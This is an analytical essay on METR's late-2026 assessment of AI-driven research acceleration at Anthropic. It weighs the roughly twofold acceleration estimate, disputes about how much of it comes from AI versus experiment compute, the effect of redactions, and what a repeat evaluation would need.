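In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That threshold appears to be the same factor of two. It can serve as an early warning because the section is about a later danger, in which AI automates research in fields where fast progress could be catastrophic. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for ignoring large accelerations short of full automation. The August report improved on this by estimating such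 an acceleration.

The review came out 16 weeks after the period it covered. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the earlier rate, they progressed as much in those 16 weeks as they previously would have in more than seven months. An early warning is less useful if the outside review of it comes a model generation later.

### The share-offering filing

In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its earlier statements were weaker. In June, the company had said AI's effect was well short of a sustained doubling. In late September, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

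Companies have a legal reason to mention every serious risk in such a filing, so the wording may be more cautious than Anthropic's researchers would choose. The phrase "may imminently meet" also means that Anthropic did not consider the threshold met.

Cotra disagreed within days. After comparing METR's assessment with the policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted text.

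The word "expects" in the policy favours Cotra's reading. Suppose Anthropic's current pace is 1.8 times the fastest earlier one, and the company forecasts that its next model will raise this to 2.1. Then it already expects a doubling and meets the first condition before that model exists. On a stricter reading, the company has to expect that the doubling is happening now. Anthropic could remove this ambiguity by stating how far ahead the expected doubling can be and how likely it has to be.

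### What METR did at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on the same day as its review. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff.

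Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR also saw staff surveys, the company's own analyses of its speed-up and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that the access was better than METR had expected. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests.

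METR did not run the unreleased models, and had not asked to. It therefore relied on Anthropic's own test scores for the models that matter most to the recent trend. If Anthropic had tested its newest models with a better harness than it used for older ones, some of the apparent acceleration would come from the harness.

Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most of its employees. These dates place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. A model can start helping to build its successor around this date, so it is a better starting point for the contribution lag than the public release date.

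METR took no payment. It is funded by donations but accepts access and free tokens from AI companies, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). At Anthropic, it used the tokens mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised a company's redactions. This problem is more serious than the job conflict because it affects every evaluator who depends on an invitation.

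### How firm the factor of two is

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index | 1.9 | Growth since October 2025 compared with the earlier rate |
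| 95% interval | 1.5–2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 | Mainly different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | A wider set of models |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

The 95% interval is the least useful of these ranges because it leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and about the assumptions behind the index. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, as Brinsa notes, so the scores alone can't rule out an acceleration of only 10%.

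According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is a correction and 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If so, including the competitors' scores distorts the comparison, and 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. An evaluator could test which explanation is right by giving old and new models from several companies a new set of tests that no company has trained for.

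Another problem is that METR compared the recent pace with the average over 19 months, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR listed an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate might be too high. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20% above that average, a factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 under the policy. A correction that large seems unlikely unless the faster period came before early 2024, because the company's scores rose in a nearly straight line from then on.

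The policy also concerns overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers only tasks with clear answers. Models have improved less evenly at work that needs judgement, which is the best reason to doubt that Anthropic has met its first condition. But a large part of AI research consists of well-specified tasks, such as making a kernel faster or lowering a loss, where researchers have a number to optimise. Faster progress on those tasks can speed up development of the next model even if models' judgement improves slowly.

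### What METR attributes to AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. Its only confident claim about the causes was that training compute had not started to grow faster.

METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the trend first steepened in late 2025. This is compatible with the 80% figure, because the causes of a steady pace can change. Suppose the models used to gain 13.6 points a year and now gain 27.2. In late 2025, new training methods might have supplied 9 of the 13.6 extra points and AI the rest. A year later, the methods have yielded most of their gains and supply 2.7 points, while AI supplies 10.9, or 80%. The trend line has the same slope throughout, so nobody could see this change in the benchmark scores. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for believing that something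 like this happened are among the redacted material.

The published interviews are less conclusive. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

Hiring alone probably doesn't explain the increase. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the total pace with no extra experiment compute requires a labour uplift of 5.4, and hiring helps less than an equal uplift. To do this by hiring alone, Anthropic would have needed well over five times as many researchers as it would have had with normal growth. Hiring could still account for part of the increase, and METR saw the staff numbers needed to estimate how much.

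The staff's own estimates of their speed add little evidence. The twelvefold uplift that Cotra cites came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers reported "signs of life", or early hints that it soon might. If AI accounts for most of the acceleration, it has done so mainly by helping researchers test more ideas, and those extra tests need chips.

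### Tadepalli's objection

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is separate. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when researchers become more productive, their laboratory has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Counting the acceleration from those chips separately brings AI's share below half.

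The argument uses Greenblatt's model. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the laboratory also multiplies its experiment compute by *K*, then

software pace = *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, gives the same three figures for Tadepalli's post.

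A laboratory would raise compute as much as productivity only if it could buy any amount at the same price. In practice, it may have to outbid other buyers or take chips away from customers and training runs. Let *C* be experiment compute relative to its normal level, and let the price of one more unit rise in proportion to *C*^η. The laboratory should keep adding compute until another unit costs as much as the progress it brings:

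*C*^η = *K*^0.55 × *C*^(−0.55)

and therefore

*C* = *K*^(0.55/(0.55 + η))

When η is 0, the price is constant and *C* equals *K*, as Tadepalli assumes. The table shows what happens when the price rises. The second column is for researchers who have become four times as productive.

| Price of further compute each time *C* doubles | Experiment compute if *K* is 4 | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
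|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 times normal | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 2.0 times normal | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times as high | 1.6 times normal | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.5 times normal | 81% | 64% |

Barlark reports that by Tadepalli's numbers, AI's share reaches 80% only if the price rises by a factor of about 2.5 with each doubling. This matches the table if the share is of the joint gain from AI and compute. AI would account for 80% of the whole acceleration only if Anthropic had added no experiment compute beyond its normal growth.

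The claim that AI's share is below half is much more fragile. In this model, the share passes 50% if the price rises by more than about 15% with each doubling, which was quite possible given how scarce chips were in 2026. But if the labour exponent is one-third, as laboratories' spending suggests, the price would have to rise by about 70% with each doubling.

Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic may have been slow to move its chips. According to Barlark, AI would get its 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that very hard to believe, because dividing up compute is one of the most closely watched decisions in a frontier laboratory. The interviews give the argument some support, since people who test far more ideas normally use more chips. METR also reported no significant bottleneck in experiment compute for the next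 twelve months, which would make sense if Anthropic could keep adding compute.

None of this shows that Anthropic did add extra experiment compute. Knowing how fast experiment compute grew in the year to October 2026, and how fast it grew before, would largely settle the question. Suppose it normally tripled each year but grew sixfold in that one. In Greenblatt's model, growing by twice the usual factor would make software progress 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Doubling the total pace requires software progress to be about 2.54 times as fast, so the extra chips would account for about a third of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If experiment compute had only tripled again, it would account for none of the increase.

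### Whether the extra compute counts as AI's effect

If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had given its researchers more ideas worth testing, the whole 80% is an effect of AI, since without AI the company would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips. If it would have bought the chips anyway, for example because it had raised more money, only the 44% is. Both figures come from the same data but rest on different assumptions about a laboratory without AI.

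The narrower figure is often more useful for a forecast. If AI doubles researchers' productivity again and the laboratory also doubles its experiment compute, software progress will be twice as fast as now. If the laboratory can't get more chips, progress will be only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast.

The accounting also affects how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Cotra's estimate of an uplift of around ten assumed that compute had not grown faster than usual. If Anthropic matched every gain in productivity with an equal gain in experiment compute, an uplift of about 2.5 would be enough to double the total pace, before accounting for diminishing returns. Kwa's central estimate from Anthropic's code output is also about 2.5. Tadepalli's account therefore implies a smaller change in daily work than Cotra's for the same change in the pace of progress.

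Anthropic's second condition excludes acceleration that comes from compute. Read literally, this could exclude chips the company bought because of AI. But the condition requires only that AI is plausibly the cause, and at 44%, AI would still be the largest single cause in Tadepalli's split. AI also doesn't have to double the pace by itself. If it did, even METR's estimate would fall short, because 80% of a doubling is only a factor of 1.8.

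Tadepalli concludes that the result favours regulating the compute used for research. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether the chips count as a separate cause of the speedup or a consequence of AI. In either case, if Anthropic had matched a 2.5-fold uplift with compute, a rule holding its experiments to their normal growth would have cut software progress from 2.5 times its old pace to about 1.7 times, and total progress from twice its old pace to about 1.4 times.

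### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment and used it to remove key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed the redacted subjects in a table, so readers know what kinds of information are missing. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

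Of METR's two main conclusions, readers can check the one about the pace of progress more easily than the one about its cause. The public AECI analysis has a central estimate of 1.9 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9. That is close to METR's overall estimate of about 2, and METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The hidden evidence seems to have made METR more confident that some acceleration is real without changing its estimate of the size much. For the cause, readers have some interview quotations, one firm statement about training compute and the 80% figure, but no calculation they can repeat that leads to that figure.

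Mowshowitz thinks METR implies that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true for the pace, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain. Someone who saw all the evidence might still disagree with the 80%.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to make faster progress. The second reason is serious because, if the redacted pages describe which training methods gave the largest gains, publishing them could cause more of the acceleration that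 METR was trying to measure.

That reason applies much less to totals. A competitor would learn little about how to train a model from the sum of a year's compute multipliers, or from the growth of experiment compute rounded to the nearest factor of two. Those figures would let outsiders test both METR's attribution and Tadepalli's.

Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The check would not have settled how much compute went to experiments, but it would have given an outsider's view of Anthropic's compute records, which nobody outside the company has published.

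### What the public record supports and what a repeat would need

Judging from public information alone, Anthropic's models have probably improved faster since October 2025 on tasks with clear answers. A doubling of the rate of improvement is a reasonable central estimate, though an increase of 30% or 40% would also fit. AI plausibly caused a large part of the increase, and Anthropic's second condition requires only that this be plausible. The public can't derive AI's share, and anyone who quotes 80% is relying on METR's judgement.

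The record therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Cotra's view that it has is reasonable if one accepts METR's central estimate, treats well-specified tasks as representative of overall capability and gives weight to the word "expects". Anthropic's "may imminently meet" is also defensible, since the central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. The difference should matter little for the company's precautions. An estimate of two that could be three is reason enough to prepare the safeguards, and waiting for proof would take several months, during which the models would keep improving.

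To repeat the assessment, evaluators would need access that METR did not have. They should be able to run the unreleased models themselves, with the same harness and budget for old and new models. They would also need at least two years of monthly figures for experiment compute and a contribution ledger for each recent model, so that they could calculate AI's share instead of guessing it.

Before the work starts, Anthropic could commit to publishing the acceleration factor, the growth of experiment compute and a range for AI's share, whatever the results. This commitment would fit in its policy, which already has sections on redactions and outside reviewers' access. Mowshowitz goes further and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full text without the company's consent.

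Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators. If two of them analysed the raw data separately, any disagreement over AI's share would at least be visible. By contrast, readers of METR's assessment know only that its team was not unanimous. Permanent evaluators could also update the estimate for each new internal model, instead of repeating eleven weeks of work.
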